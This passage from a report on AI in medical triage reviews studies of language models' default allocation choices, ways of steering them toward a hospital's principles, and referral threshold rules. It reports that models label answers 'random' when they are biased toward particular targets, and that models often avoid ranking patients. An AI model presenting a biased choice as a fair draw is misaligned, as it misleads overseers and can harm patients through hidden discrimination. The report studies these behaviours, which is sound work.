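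A second experiment used eight patient profiles that combined age (30 or 70), rare or frequent drinking, and good health or skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, sometimes passing over a young patient who drank frequently and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who rarely drank. Such rules are called lexicographic because, as in alphabetical order, the second factor matters only when the first is tied. A hospital might reasonably adopt a strict order, but nobody had chosen the ones these models followed, and the models disagreed about whether age or drinking came first.

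The order could also change with how the researchers asked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but put age first when each pair came in a fresh conversation. A tester who used only one of these formats would have reported one order as a firm default and missed the other.

The researchers then added a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it at fairly similar rates across the 14 pairs, but most models almost never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though much less often than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

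### When only past behaviour differs

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce found nearly the reverse in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026). They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering), for a total of 19 configurations. The models read about two patients, A and B, who both need a kidney. B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, but has stopped, is unlikely to relapse, and has the same prospects of recovery and life expectancy as A. The models could choose A, choose B or "decide randomly". The researchers ran each configuration in ten separate sessions and took the human answers from an earlier study that used the same questions.

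People chose A 67.6 percent of the time and B 3.2 percent, which leaves about 29 percent for the random option. Reasoning models chose A 9.4 percent of the time, and non-reasoning models 24.7 percent. Across all configurations, the models chose the random option in 82.6 percent of trials.

The models held B at least partly responsible. In a related set of cases, they rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated it at 4.42. But the models considered it more unfair to let that responsibility affect who gets the kidney, rating the unfairness at an average of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues call this difference between blaming a patient and acting on the blame the judgment-consequence gap.

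Part of the gap arises because models and people judge blame differently. The models chose A in 24.2 percent of trials when B had known the risk, but in only 7.5 percent when B had no easy way of knowing. Whether B had known made little difference to people's answers. Even when B had known, the models usually gave the two patients an equal chance.

A few models behaved quite differently. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose at random, while GPT-5.4-mini chose B, the patient with the harmful past, in about a fifth of trials. A hospital therefore can't infer one model's default from the average across models.

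The preference for chance also weakened under some conditions. In the main experiment, each session ran through many scenarios in one conversation. When the researchers asked every question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent. They also reworded the third option for five of the models:

| Wording of the third option | Share of trials in which models chose it |
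|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

Hosseini and colleagues take the drop in the last row as evidence that the models favour equal chances and are not merely avoiding a decision. The drop supports this to some extent, but the models still declined to choose in most trials, so much of the appeal of "decide randomly" may be that it avoids ranking the two patients. That would matter in a hospital because a refusal, unlike a lottery, doesn't settle who gets the kidney.

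Extended reasoning did not bring the models closer to people. In the seven models tested with and without it, it raised the rate of random choice from 81.5 to 88.0 percent, with most of the increase coming from two models. The researchers examined 279 written rationales from trials in which a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. By a keyword count, 97 percent acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside. This shows that the models did not overlook B's past, but a stated reason is weak evidence of what produced a choice.

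### Why only one study found a preference for chance

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict to the patients' characteristics. In the earlier study, the patients differed in age, dependents or health, which people commonly treat as relevant, so the models had a basis for choosing. In the later study, the patients differed only in past behaviour, which most models did not use to choose between them.

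Some details in both studies support this account. When Dickerson and colleagues asked about each pair in a fresh conversation, three models did start flipping coins for pairs that differed only in drinking. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a hip replacement scenario, in which smoking affects the outcome of treatment, not just the patient's blame, because it raises the risk of infection after surgery. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the non-smoker there in 85 percent of trials, although it had always chosen at random in the kidney and lung cancer scenarios. But most other models changed little.

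Other results suggest that models don't always ignore culpability. Most models in the earlier study chose the lighter drinker when nothing else differed, though they may have been responding to an expected medical difference, since the descriptions did not say that both patients would do equally well after a transplant. But in another set of cases, many of the models would not let child dependents or drinking habits outweigh a patient's record of serious crimes, and a criminal record is a poor predictor of how well a kidney will work. The newer models may also behave differently from the earlier ones, since only Llama 3.3 70B was in both studies.

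The later result is also weaker evidence about lotteries than it first seems, because A and B have the same prospects, so saving the most lives and saving the most life-years both produce a tie. The sample target for the ventilator would break that tie with a draw. Of the principles discussed so far, only moral desert clearly favours A. A model that always maximised survival and used chance only for ties would give exactly the answers Hosseini and colleagues observed. Nothing in their results suggests that a model would draw lots among the four ventilator patients, whose prospects differ. In the earlier study's most contested cases, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years gained, which suggests a utilitarian default when prognoses differ.

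### Justice in rare-disease cases

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* looked for defaults in a wider range of decisions. Its researchers used GPT-4.1 to draft short cases based on real disease data, had people with medical or biomedical backgrounds review them, and kept 208. Each case offers two defensible actions that serve different values. The values are autonomy (respecting the patient's own decision), beneficence (improving the patient's health), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (sharing scarce resources fairly). The 11 models saw the case without these labels and answered with a single letter. The researchers then calculated:

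- win rate of a value = cases in which the model chose the action serving that value ÷ cases in which that value was at stake

Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57 percent in Qwen3-14B to 70 percent in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers divided justice into four kinds: helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, distributing resources equally and maximising overall benefit. When the models chose justice, they most often chose equal distribution. The researchers worry that models with this default would give too little weight to how ill a patient is.

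That worry is reasonable, but the study uses the label "equal distribution" for the question of whether a very expensive therapy, at perhaps $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. This is different from giving patients equal chances, and a utilitarian could refuse the same therapy because the money would save more lives elsewhere. The benchmark also didn't test justice against nonmaleficence, because all the cases that set the two against each other failed the quality checks.

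The choices also varied with who was making the decision. In three GPT models, the odds of choosing the action that served autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was making the decision as when a committee was. The researchers call this an authority bias, but they compared different cases rather than changing only the decision-maker within a case, so other differences may explain some of the effect. About nine in ten of these models' answers to justice cases involved a committee, which makes it hard to separate a preference for justice from a response to committees. A hospital could check for the effect by changing only the named decision-maker in its own prompts.

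### Comparing models with physicians

The physician study by Chandak and colleagues, first titled *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, did not find that justice generally comes first. Its 50 dilemmas use the same four values. For each case, reviewers recorded whether each option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting the second option's rating from the first's gives a difference, *d*, for each value. The researchers then found the weights, *w*, that best fit a decision-maker's choices:

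- log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

If someone keeps choosing the option that protects autonomy at the expense of other values, autonomy receives a large weight. The researchers rescaled each decision-maker's four weights to add up to 100 percent. The table shows the weights for the 25 physicians as a group and for five of the models.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
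|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Justice came first in only three of the 12 models in the main comparison. The prompts may partly explain why this result differs from the rare-disease study. Chandak and colleagues told each model that it was an experienced physician advising its patient, whereas most of the rare-disease cases about justice had a committee in charge. The two sets of cases also differ in many other ways, so neither study establishes a general ranking of values that a hospital could assume for triage.

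The percentages are uncertain, because only six of the 12 models kept the same top value when other physicians rated the options and the researchers recalculated the weights. The comparison with physicians was more robust. Eight models were at least as close to the physicians' pooled weights as many individual physicians were. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy much less weight.

The individual choices were firmer than the value profiles. When the researchers removed the instruction to pick an option, about 99 percent of responses still recommended one. Models were no more likely to vary their answers on cases that divided the physicians than on other cases. In a separate test of three models, rewording the value-laden parts of a case changed fewer than 9 percent of answers on average, compared with 3 percent when the researchers repeated the original case. Reversing the values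 at stake, for example by having the patient want the opposite treatment, changed 23 percent.

This near-determinism makes a default easier to measure, but it also increases the default's effect. If a case divides doctors 55 to 45, the advice patients get will depend on which doctor they see, whereas nearly all patients who consult the same model will get the same advice. Asking the model again will not give a patient a real second opinion. An update can also change the advice for everyone at once. In six of the 50 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's.

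### Bias, norm or product of training

The models in the kidney study leaned toward equal treatment. This is a bias if the standard is what most people chose, but Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the human answer is right. The survey participants were mainly from Western, educated populations, and a survey majority does not set a hospital's allocation principle. The Institute of Medicine's framework excludes social worth from crisis decisions, and Broome's theory supports a lottery between people with equal claims. When two patients have the same prospects, the models' answer is at least as defensible as the human majority's.

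Equal treatment is harder to defend when patients' needs or prospects differ. A model that ignored those differences would waste ventilators under a rule to save the most lives, and could fail the worst off under a rule that favours them. It could also breach the duty under American law to make reasonable modifications for disabled patients.

Training probably contributes to the models' leaning towards equal chances. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. Hosseini and colleagues accept that this process penalises answers that look discriminatory and so plausibly encourages equal chances. They doubt that it explains everything, because the models also rate the alternative as unfair and because extended reasoning strengthens the pattern. But training could still explain both findings, since it can shape a model's ratings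 and reasoning as well as its choices. Testing the same model before and after this training would be more informative. Knowing where a norm came from would not settle whether it is a good one, since people also learn their ideas of fairness.

A hospital can leave that question open and compare the model's default with its own principle case by case. Most of the models in the later kidney study already match a rule that breaks ties by random draw, though Llama 4 Scout does not. Agreement on ties does not show whether a model will follow a rule that gives priority to the patient with the larger gain in survival. Further training can change a default, as Dickerson and colleagues showed with a small set of human decisions. A default may also reflect an unstated view of which medical mistakes are worse, such as how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed emergency.

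### Choosing a draw and carrying one out

The kidney study offered "decide randomly" as an answer but did not hold a draw. If a hospital let the model pick the winner, the odds might be far from equal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a coin flip 200 times gave heads 85 percent of the time. If heads stood for the patient listed first, that patient would win about 85 draws in 100. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, the model gave 7 in 97 percent of calls. When the range was 1 to 100, it favoured 42, and forbidding 42 mostly moved the preference to 37.

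The bias can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models' coin tosses were nearly even in one language but heavily favoured one side in another. A hospital that tested its lottery only in English might therefore run it unfairly for cases written in Spanish.

A model may also describe a choice as random when it is not. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined this in tests of social bias that force a model to choose between two options. For two models across five sets of tests, between 65 and 98 percent of the supposedly random answers were not random, and the models favoured particular targets. Telling models to answer randomly did not solve the problem. In triage, such a preference could bring back the discrimination a lottery is meant to prevent, even though the record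 would show a fair draw.

The model should therefore decide only whether the rule requires a lottery and which patients are in it. A separate random number generator can then pick the winner, as in Pittsburgh's lottery for COVID-19 drugs.

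## Steering with instructions, examples and training

A hospital that dislikes a model's default behaviour can try to steer it towards a chosen principle. The simplest way is to state the principle in the instructions. Developers can also show the model examples, train it further on selected decisions, or alter its internal state while it runs. With all these methods, the model still chooses the patient.

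### A dataset with labelled choices

Much of the triage work uses the 62 scenarios that Hu and colleagues published in 2024, now known as the Medical Triage Alignment dataset. Most scenarios test a single attribute, and each answer option is labelled high or low on that attribute. The researchers also wrote two sets of instructions for each attribute, which the table summarises.

| Attribute | Scenarios | High level | Low level |
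|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Save the most people, even by withholding care that is unlikely to help | Allocate by personal feelings or by values such as kindness and loyalty |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favour people hurt while helping others or blameless for their injuries | Go by urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct |
| Continuing care | 12 | Stay with current patients | Switch to new patients if overall results would improve |
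| Risk aversion | 8 | Prefer a narrow range of outcomes | Take risks for a better outcome |
| Fairness | 6 | Ignore identity, status, relationships and past actions | Favour friends, one's own group and people of high status |
| Protocol focus | 3 | Follow the rules without exceptions | Make exceptions when a rule seems to give a worse result |

One scenario tests continuing care with a choice between keeping an armed robber in an ambulance and swapping him for a clerk. Keeping him is labeled "high" and swapping him is labeled "low". But a model that didn't factor in patients' conduct would also keep him. When Hu and colleagues prompted Llama 2 13B for high continuing care, it kept the robber and cited both continuing care and not judging patients by their conduct. We therefore can't tell from a single correct answer which attribute the model was following.

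Some labels depend on how one reads the definition. In the scenario with six casualties, the "high risk aversion" option gives three patients a high chance of survival and three a low one, while the alternative gives all six a moderate chance. Suppose these chances are 90, 20 and 55 percent. Both options then save 3.3 people on average. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the variance in the number of survivors is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the six patients, where *p* is each patient's chance of survival:

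- unequal chances: 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.75
- equal chances: 6 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 1.49

The unequal option makes the total more predictable, which supports the label. Someone who thought of risk as the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest patients would reverse the label.

The utilitarian instructions don't specify whether to count lives or years of life, and that choice determines how patients A and B rank against each other among the four ventilator patients. The instructions are to do the greatest good for the greatest number, but they also mention "the likely trajectory of a patient post-treatment".

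### Voting with opposite instructions

A language model can give different answers to the same question. A common remedy, called self-consistency, is to collect several answers and take the majority. Hu and colleagues adapted this into a weighted vote. They collected five answers under the target instructions, which counted as votes for the options chosen, and five under the opposite instructions, which counted as votes against the options chosen.

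In this invented example, the target is high fairness, and the choice is whether to treat a badly wounded private or a lightly wounded officer first.

| | Private first | Officer first |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers under high fairness | 2 | 3 |
| Five answers under low fairness | 0 | 5 |
| Score | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

An unweighted majority vote under the high-fairness instructions would put the officer first. The weighted vote puts the private first because the instructions moved the model toward that choice, though not far enough to overcome its default. In effect, the weighted vote removes the default and keeps the change the instructions caused.

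With two options, this method reverses its decision on the same ten answers if the target switches from high to low. A difference of one answer between the two sets is enough to decide the case, even if it is due to chance. If all ten answers agree, both options score zero and neither wins. The method also requires an opposite for every principle. Low fairness is a plausible opposite of high fairness, but the opposite of saving the most lives could be a lottery, sickest first or favouritism.

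The table gives the average accuracy for high and low targets. All four models are old and small by current standards, so the results matter mainly as a test of the method.

| Model | No target (high / low) | Instructions only (high / low) | Instructions and weighted vote (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6% / 39.4% | 58.3% / 38.6% | 46.5% / 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5% / 45.5% | 73.0% / 64.2% | 80.5% / 84.9% |
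| Llama 2 7B | 54.9% / 45.1% | 68.9% / 54.8% | 75.0% / 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% / 50.6% | 79.6% / 76.1% | 83.0% / 86.4% |

The benefit of voting came from the opposite instructions. For Llama 2 13B, five answers under the target instructions alone were no better than one. With one answer under each set of instructions, accuracy on high targets fell to 66.3 percent, probably because the two answers often agreed and cancelled out. Falcon hardly responded to the instructions, so voting had little to amplify. With voting, its accuracy became more balanced between high and low targets but fell slightly on average.

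### Why 50 percent means no steering

In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran and colleagues tested newer models using instructions without voting. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so each prompt has one fixed answer. The table shows accuracy for each attribute, averaged over high and low targets.

| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
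|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing care | 87.5% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Moral desert | 83.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Protocol focus | 83.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Fairness | 75.0% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Risk aversion | 56.3% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 64.3% | 69.0% | 64.3% | 73.8% |
| Mean | 75.0% | 65.7% | 75.3% | 74.1% |

A model without a target gives the same answer for high and low targets, so it scores 50 percent whatever its values are. The only exception in these results was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 41.7 percent, or 5 out of 12, on fairness without a target. It would get this score if one of its six answers matched neither label.

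Scores should therefore be read as distances from 50 percent. For any attribute:

- scenarios right for both targets − scenarios wrong for both = number of scenarios × (2 × accuracy − 1)

For utilitarianism, if no scenario was wrong for both targets, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to suit the target in 10 of the 21 scenarios, and Mistral and Qwen did so in only 6 each. Even Llama, the best of these models, therefore did so in fewer than half of the scenarios, despite an accuracy of 73.8 percent.

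Utilitarianism is also the attribute closest to the principle of saving the most lives, which underlies many hospital protocols. It may be hard to steer because its low level is vague. A model told to act on kindness, fairness or loyalty could still reasonably choose to save the most people. Hu and colleagues also found utilitarianism to be one of the harder attributes to steer.

Larger models were not clearly easier to steer. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral had almost the same mean as models five and ten times its size, whereas Hu and colleagues had found the larger Llama 2 more responsive than the smaller one. Llama 2 13B with weighted voting averaged about 85 percent, higher than any of the four. Ravichandran and colleagues also tested two versions of Kaleido, a model that rates how relevant a value is to an action and whether the action supports it. The two versions averaged 80.7 and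 82.6 percent, but both scored exactly 50 percent on fairness.

A more recent paper on emergency referrals, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that instructions stating clinical priorities in plain language shifted the decisions of capable models towards those priorities.

### Aligning to a person in DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funded both triage studies. DARPA (2022) planned for its In the Moment programme to cover small-unit triage in the first phase and mass-casualty events in the second. DARPA (2023) said it aimed to develop algorithms with key attributes "aligned with trusted humans". The algorithms were therefore meant to match the profile of a particular decision-maker, whereas a hospital would use an official rule.

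In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report later results for four attributes:

- **Merit focus** is how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far someone favours patients connected to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
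- **Search or stay** is how far someone looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

The aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than baseline systems did on each of the four attributes tested alone. They also did better on several artificial combinations of two attributes, and on combinations of all four taken from real participants. This was true for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. Participants tended to trust systems more when the systems' decisions were closer to their own.

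Matching four attributes at once is an advance on the earlier experiments, which set one at a time, since a realistic allocation rule combines several considerations. But beating a baseline does not show that a system follows its target closely enough for hospital use. A civilian hospital would also want to switch off most of these attributes. American crisis standards exclude social worth, and a hospital would have no reason to favour patients from the triage officer's own unit.

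These results are also weaker evidence for steering with instructions than they seem. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), Kitware, the software company behind *ALIGN*, describes a different method, in which a language model scores each option against the attributes and a separate regression makes the final recommendation. The programme's second phase has moved from mass-casualty triage to cybersecurity.

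### Examples and training from human kidney decisions

Instructions are hard to write when the goal is to match a pattern in people's choices. Dickerson and colleagues first tried putting a few examples of a person's kidney allocation decisions in the prompt, but the models could not infer that person's preferences from them.

The researchers then trained four open models on decisions from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. As before, the descriptions gave age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last 10. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They ran the experiment once with a forced choice between two patients and once with the option to flip a coin.

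| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | With coin option, before | With coin option, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |

Training changed the models' specific preferences as well as their overall accuracy. Afterward, the models chose lighter drinkers about as often as people did and became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependents.

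An accuracy of 77 percent is better than it looks because people disagree and the model did not know whose decision it was predicting. In the earlier experiment with 14 pairs, about 17 percent of human answers went against the majority. If disagreement was similar here, a model that always predicted the majority answer would score only about 83 percent.

However, a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 77.6 percent accuracy in the forced choice, slightly better than the best language model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, and an auditor can read a small one from top to bottom. For cases described by three facts, the language model is less transparent and no more accurate.

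Before training, none of the models chose to flip a coin. After training, all of them sometimes did, but usually in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since people hesitate for personal reasons that three facts about the patients can't predict.

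A hospital would have an easier task if its rule stated exactly when to hold a draw. It could then generate thousands of cases, calculate the right answer to each, and train a model on those answers. Dickerson and colleagues trained only on human choices, which don't follow a single rule, so their results don't show how well this would work.

### Naming a moral theory

A shorter instruction names an ethical theory and leaves the model to apply it. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 models with 27 versions of the trolley problem. In the original version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. The researchers told each model that it was an ethics expert, in most runs one guided by a named theory or value, and required a yes-or-no answer.

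Without a named theory, the models pulled the lever in 66 percent of cases. Naming utilitarianism raised this to 82 percent. Naming deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, barely changed it (63 percent), and naming familial loyalty cut it to 31 percent. The models also followed familial loyalty, a principle no hospital could use, when choosing between a best friend and five strangers. They saved the friend 81 percent of the time under that principle and 13 percent under fairness.

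These rates measure how much naming a theory changes the choices, not whether the choices are right according to the theory. A rough check on that is whether the explanations match the choices. They contradicted the chosen action in 5 percent of utilitarian cases but in 14 percent of deontological ones, where a model might cite a rule against harming innocent people and still pull the lever. A hospital protocol is also a set of rules, so it is worth testing for this weakness with real protocol clauses.

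Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, studied a task closer to hospital triage. They gave an AI agent passages from texts on one ethical framework, then had it negotiate an allocation with a second agent that had no framework. In each case, eight invented patients needed different combinations of intensive care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing time and surgery. After three rounds, each agent submitted a final allocation.

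The researchers scored every allocation by several measures, each meant to represent one framework. The utilitarian measure was:

- expected survival = sum, over the patients, of (chance of survival with adequate care × share of needs met)

The table shows three of these measures for the agent with the framework, averaged over the same 50 groups of patients. The Rawlsian framework, named after the philosopher John Rawls, aims to make the worst-off patient as well off as possible. Care ethics emphasises vulnerability and relationships.

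| Agent's framework | Expected survival (higher is better) | Inequality in needs met (lower is better) | Needs met for the worst-off patient (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.268 | 0.504 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.264 | 0.673 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.302 | 0.668 |
| Prioritarian | 5.541 | 0.227 | 0.743 |
| Care ethics | 5.395 | 0.131 | 0.703 |

None of the agents did best on its own framework's measure here. The utilitarian agent came third on expected survival, the egalitarian third on equality, and the Rawlsian fourth on the position of the worst-off patient. Since all the agents had the same patients, each missed an allocation that would have scored better on its own framework's measure.

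Chaki and colleagues see this as a sign that the models lean towards prioritarianism whatever their instructions. A simpler possible explanation is that dividing six resources among eight patients is hard to calculate in prose, so an agent might accept its framework but miscalculate. The negotiation may also have led it away from the framework. The measures are crude too, because any amount of a needed resource counts as meeting the need, and a patient who would survive without care scores the same as one who would die. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital that used such an agent would get worse results by its own standard.

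Another agent can also weaken steering. When a second agent had instructions to favour patients by age, race or wealth, the Rawlsian agent's score for the worst-off patient fell from 0.668 to 0.593. A triage model may therefore follow a principle less closely in a larger system than it does when tested alone.

### Changing the model's internal state

Developers with access to a model's internals can steer it without changing the prompt. At each layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, then push the state along it:

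- new state = old state + dose × direction

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci used a more elaborate version to balance utilitarian and deontological reasoning in *Where Paths Split* (2026). They looked for layers where the two kinds of reasoning share some components before diverging, and suppressed signals to the components specific to the unwanted theory. They then extracted a direction for each theory and made the smallest change to the hidden state that gave the chosen balance. For a balance of 80 percent utilitarian and 20 percent deontological, the state's scaled score on the utilitarian direction must exceed its scaled score on the deontological direction by log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39.

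The researchers tested this on 495 everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit, measuring how likely the model was to name utilitarianism instead of deontology at the start of its answer. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, compared with stating the weights in the prompt.

| Utilitarian weight requested | Result with prompt | Result with internal changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 80% | 99% | 83% |
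| 60% | 76% | 62% |
| 40% | 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 0% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% | 1% |

The prompt worked almost perfectly at the extremes, but in between its effect tended to change abruptly rather than gradually. The internal changes followed the requested weights closely, but they were less dependable on another model, Vicuna 7B. On that model, the suppression step alone, aimed at utilitarianism, lowered the utilitarian share from 81 to 61 percent.

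This is a weak test for triage because a model can name a theory without choosing the patient that the theory favours. It is also unclear what "60 percent utilitarian" would mean for a single ventilator. The weight might set how much each life counts against a rule, or it might set how often the model decides as a utilitarian would, which is a different policy.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, made a stricter comparison. They built one direction for Kantian ethics, a form of deontology, and another for utilitarianism. Each direction was the difference between a model's hidden states when told to apply that theory and when given a neutral instruction. They scored every answer for its use of both theories. If the utilitarian direction controls utilitarianism, it should raise the utilitarian score more than the Kantian direction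 does.

It did not do so to any useful extent in the main experiment, which used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Instructions raised the score for the requested theory and lowered the score for the other, but the two directions moved both scores in much the same way. At the higher of the two main doses, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were word-for-word identical, depending on the model.

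The reason lies in how the researchers built the directions. An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral one in asking for an ethical theory at all, as well as in asking for that particular theory. Xu and Sun split the two directions accordingly:

- Kantian direction = shared part + difference
- utilitarian direction = shared part − difference

The difference made up only 5 to 8 percent of each direction's squared length. The shared part resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework. Steering along the difference alone worked better, but even stronger steering achieved at most 40 percent of the effect of instructions before answer quality fell too far. The same method separated an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it can work for some targets.

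The two studies seem to disagree about whether prompts or internal changes work better because they asked for different things. Yuan and colleagues found an advantage for internal changes mainly at intermediate weights. When they asked for only one theory, the prompt already worked almost perfectly, which fits Xu and Sun's result. Xu and Sun also scored reasoning rather than final decisions, so neither study shows how internal changes would affect who gets treated.

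For a hospital with one stated rule, the evidence favours putting the rule in the instructions. An auditor can also read the rule there, but couldn't detect a change inside the model by reading the prompt.

### No lottery and little on the worst off

The Medical Triage Alignment dataset covers utilitarianism, fairness and moral desert, but not a lottery or priority to the worst off. Its fairness attribute doesn't represent either missing principle, because it means ignoring identity, relationships and past actions, and a model could do that while always treating the patient with the largest gain in survival. The four later In the Moment attributes are even further from the standard allocation principles, since they leave out utilitarianism and fairness too.

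Chaki and colleagues partly address priority for the worst off with their Rawlsian and prioritarian agents. But their prioritarian measure gives extra weight to socially disadvantaged patients, so it does not test whether a model can put the sickest or the youngest first.

A lottery is harder to test this way because alignment accuracy requires one correct option for each case, and no single patient is the correct choice under a lottery. The test would need to include a draw as an option, and its labels would have to specify when a draw is required and who takes part. Dickerson and colleagues included a coin flip as an option, but they trained models to imitate people who chose it for their own reasons.

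One improvement would be to label the same cases under several principles. Given only B and C from the ventilator example, a model should choose B when told to save the most lives, choose C when told to treat the sickest first, and draw lots between them when told to use a lottery. Testers could then compare each principle with real alternatives instead of a vague "low" version of the same principle.

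## Separating the medical estimate from the value judgment

Instructions, examples and training all leave the final choice of patient to the language model. Another approach is to use the model only for facts or scores, such as a patient's chance of survival, and then apply a written rule to choose the patient. An auditor can then check the estimates against patients' outcomes, and the rule against the principle the hospital adopted.

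### The cost ratio and the threshold

The simplest example is emergency referral, which involves one patient and two possible mistakes, a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* expresses the value judgment as a cost ratio, *r*, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. If an unnecessary referral costs 1 unit and the patient has a probability *p* of needing emergency care, then:

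- expected cost of referring = 1 − *p*
- expected cost of not referring = *r* × *p*

Referring is the cheaper option when 1 − *p* is less than *r* × *p*, which rearranges to a simple rule:

- refer if *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

| Cost ratio | Refer if the probability is above | Patient with a 12% chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | Do not refer |
| 1 | 50% | Do not refer |
| 5 | 16.7% | Do not refer |
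| 10 | 9.1% | Refer |
| 100 | 1.0% | Refer |

Two doctors could agree on the 12 percent and still disagree about referral, because one uses a ratio of 5 and the other a ratio of 10. Neither has made a medical mistake. A remote clinic and a crowded city emergency department might reasonably choose different ratios.

Researchers can also use the rule in reverse to infer a model's default ratio when nobody has given it one. If the model refers patients whenever its own estimate is above 20 percent, it behaves as though *r* were 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

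### Why ChatGPT Health missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people on how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, and the service had to pick one of four answers, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

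Those 64 responses covered only two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service missed no emergencies in another 128 responses, which covered textbook emergencies such as stroke.

ChatGPT Health caught 48 percent of emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients to the emergency department. It may have failed to recognise the danger in the cases it missed, or it may have recognised the danger but required too high a risk before referring patients. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* tried to separate these explanations using GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service. GPT-5-mini and the other models tested all ranked patients well by risk. Given one emergency and one non-emergency at random, they assigned the emergency the higher probability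 about 95 to 99 percent of the time.

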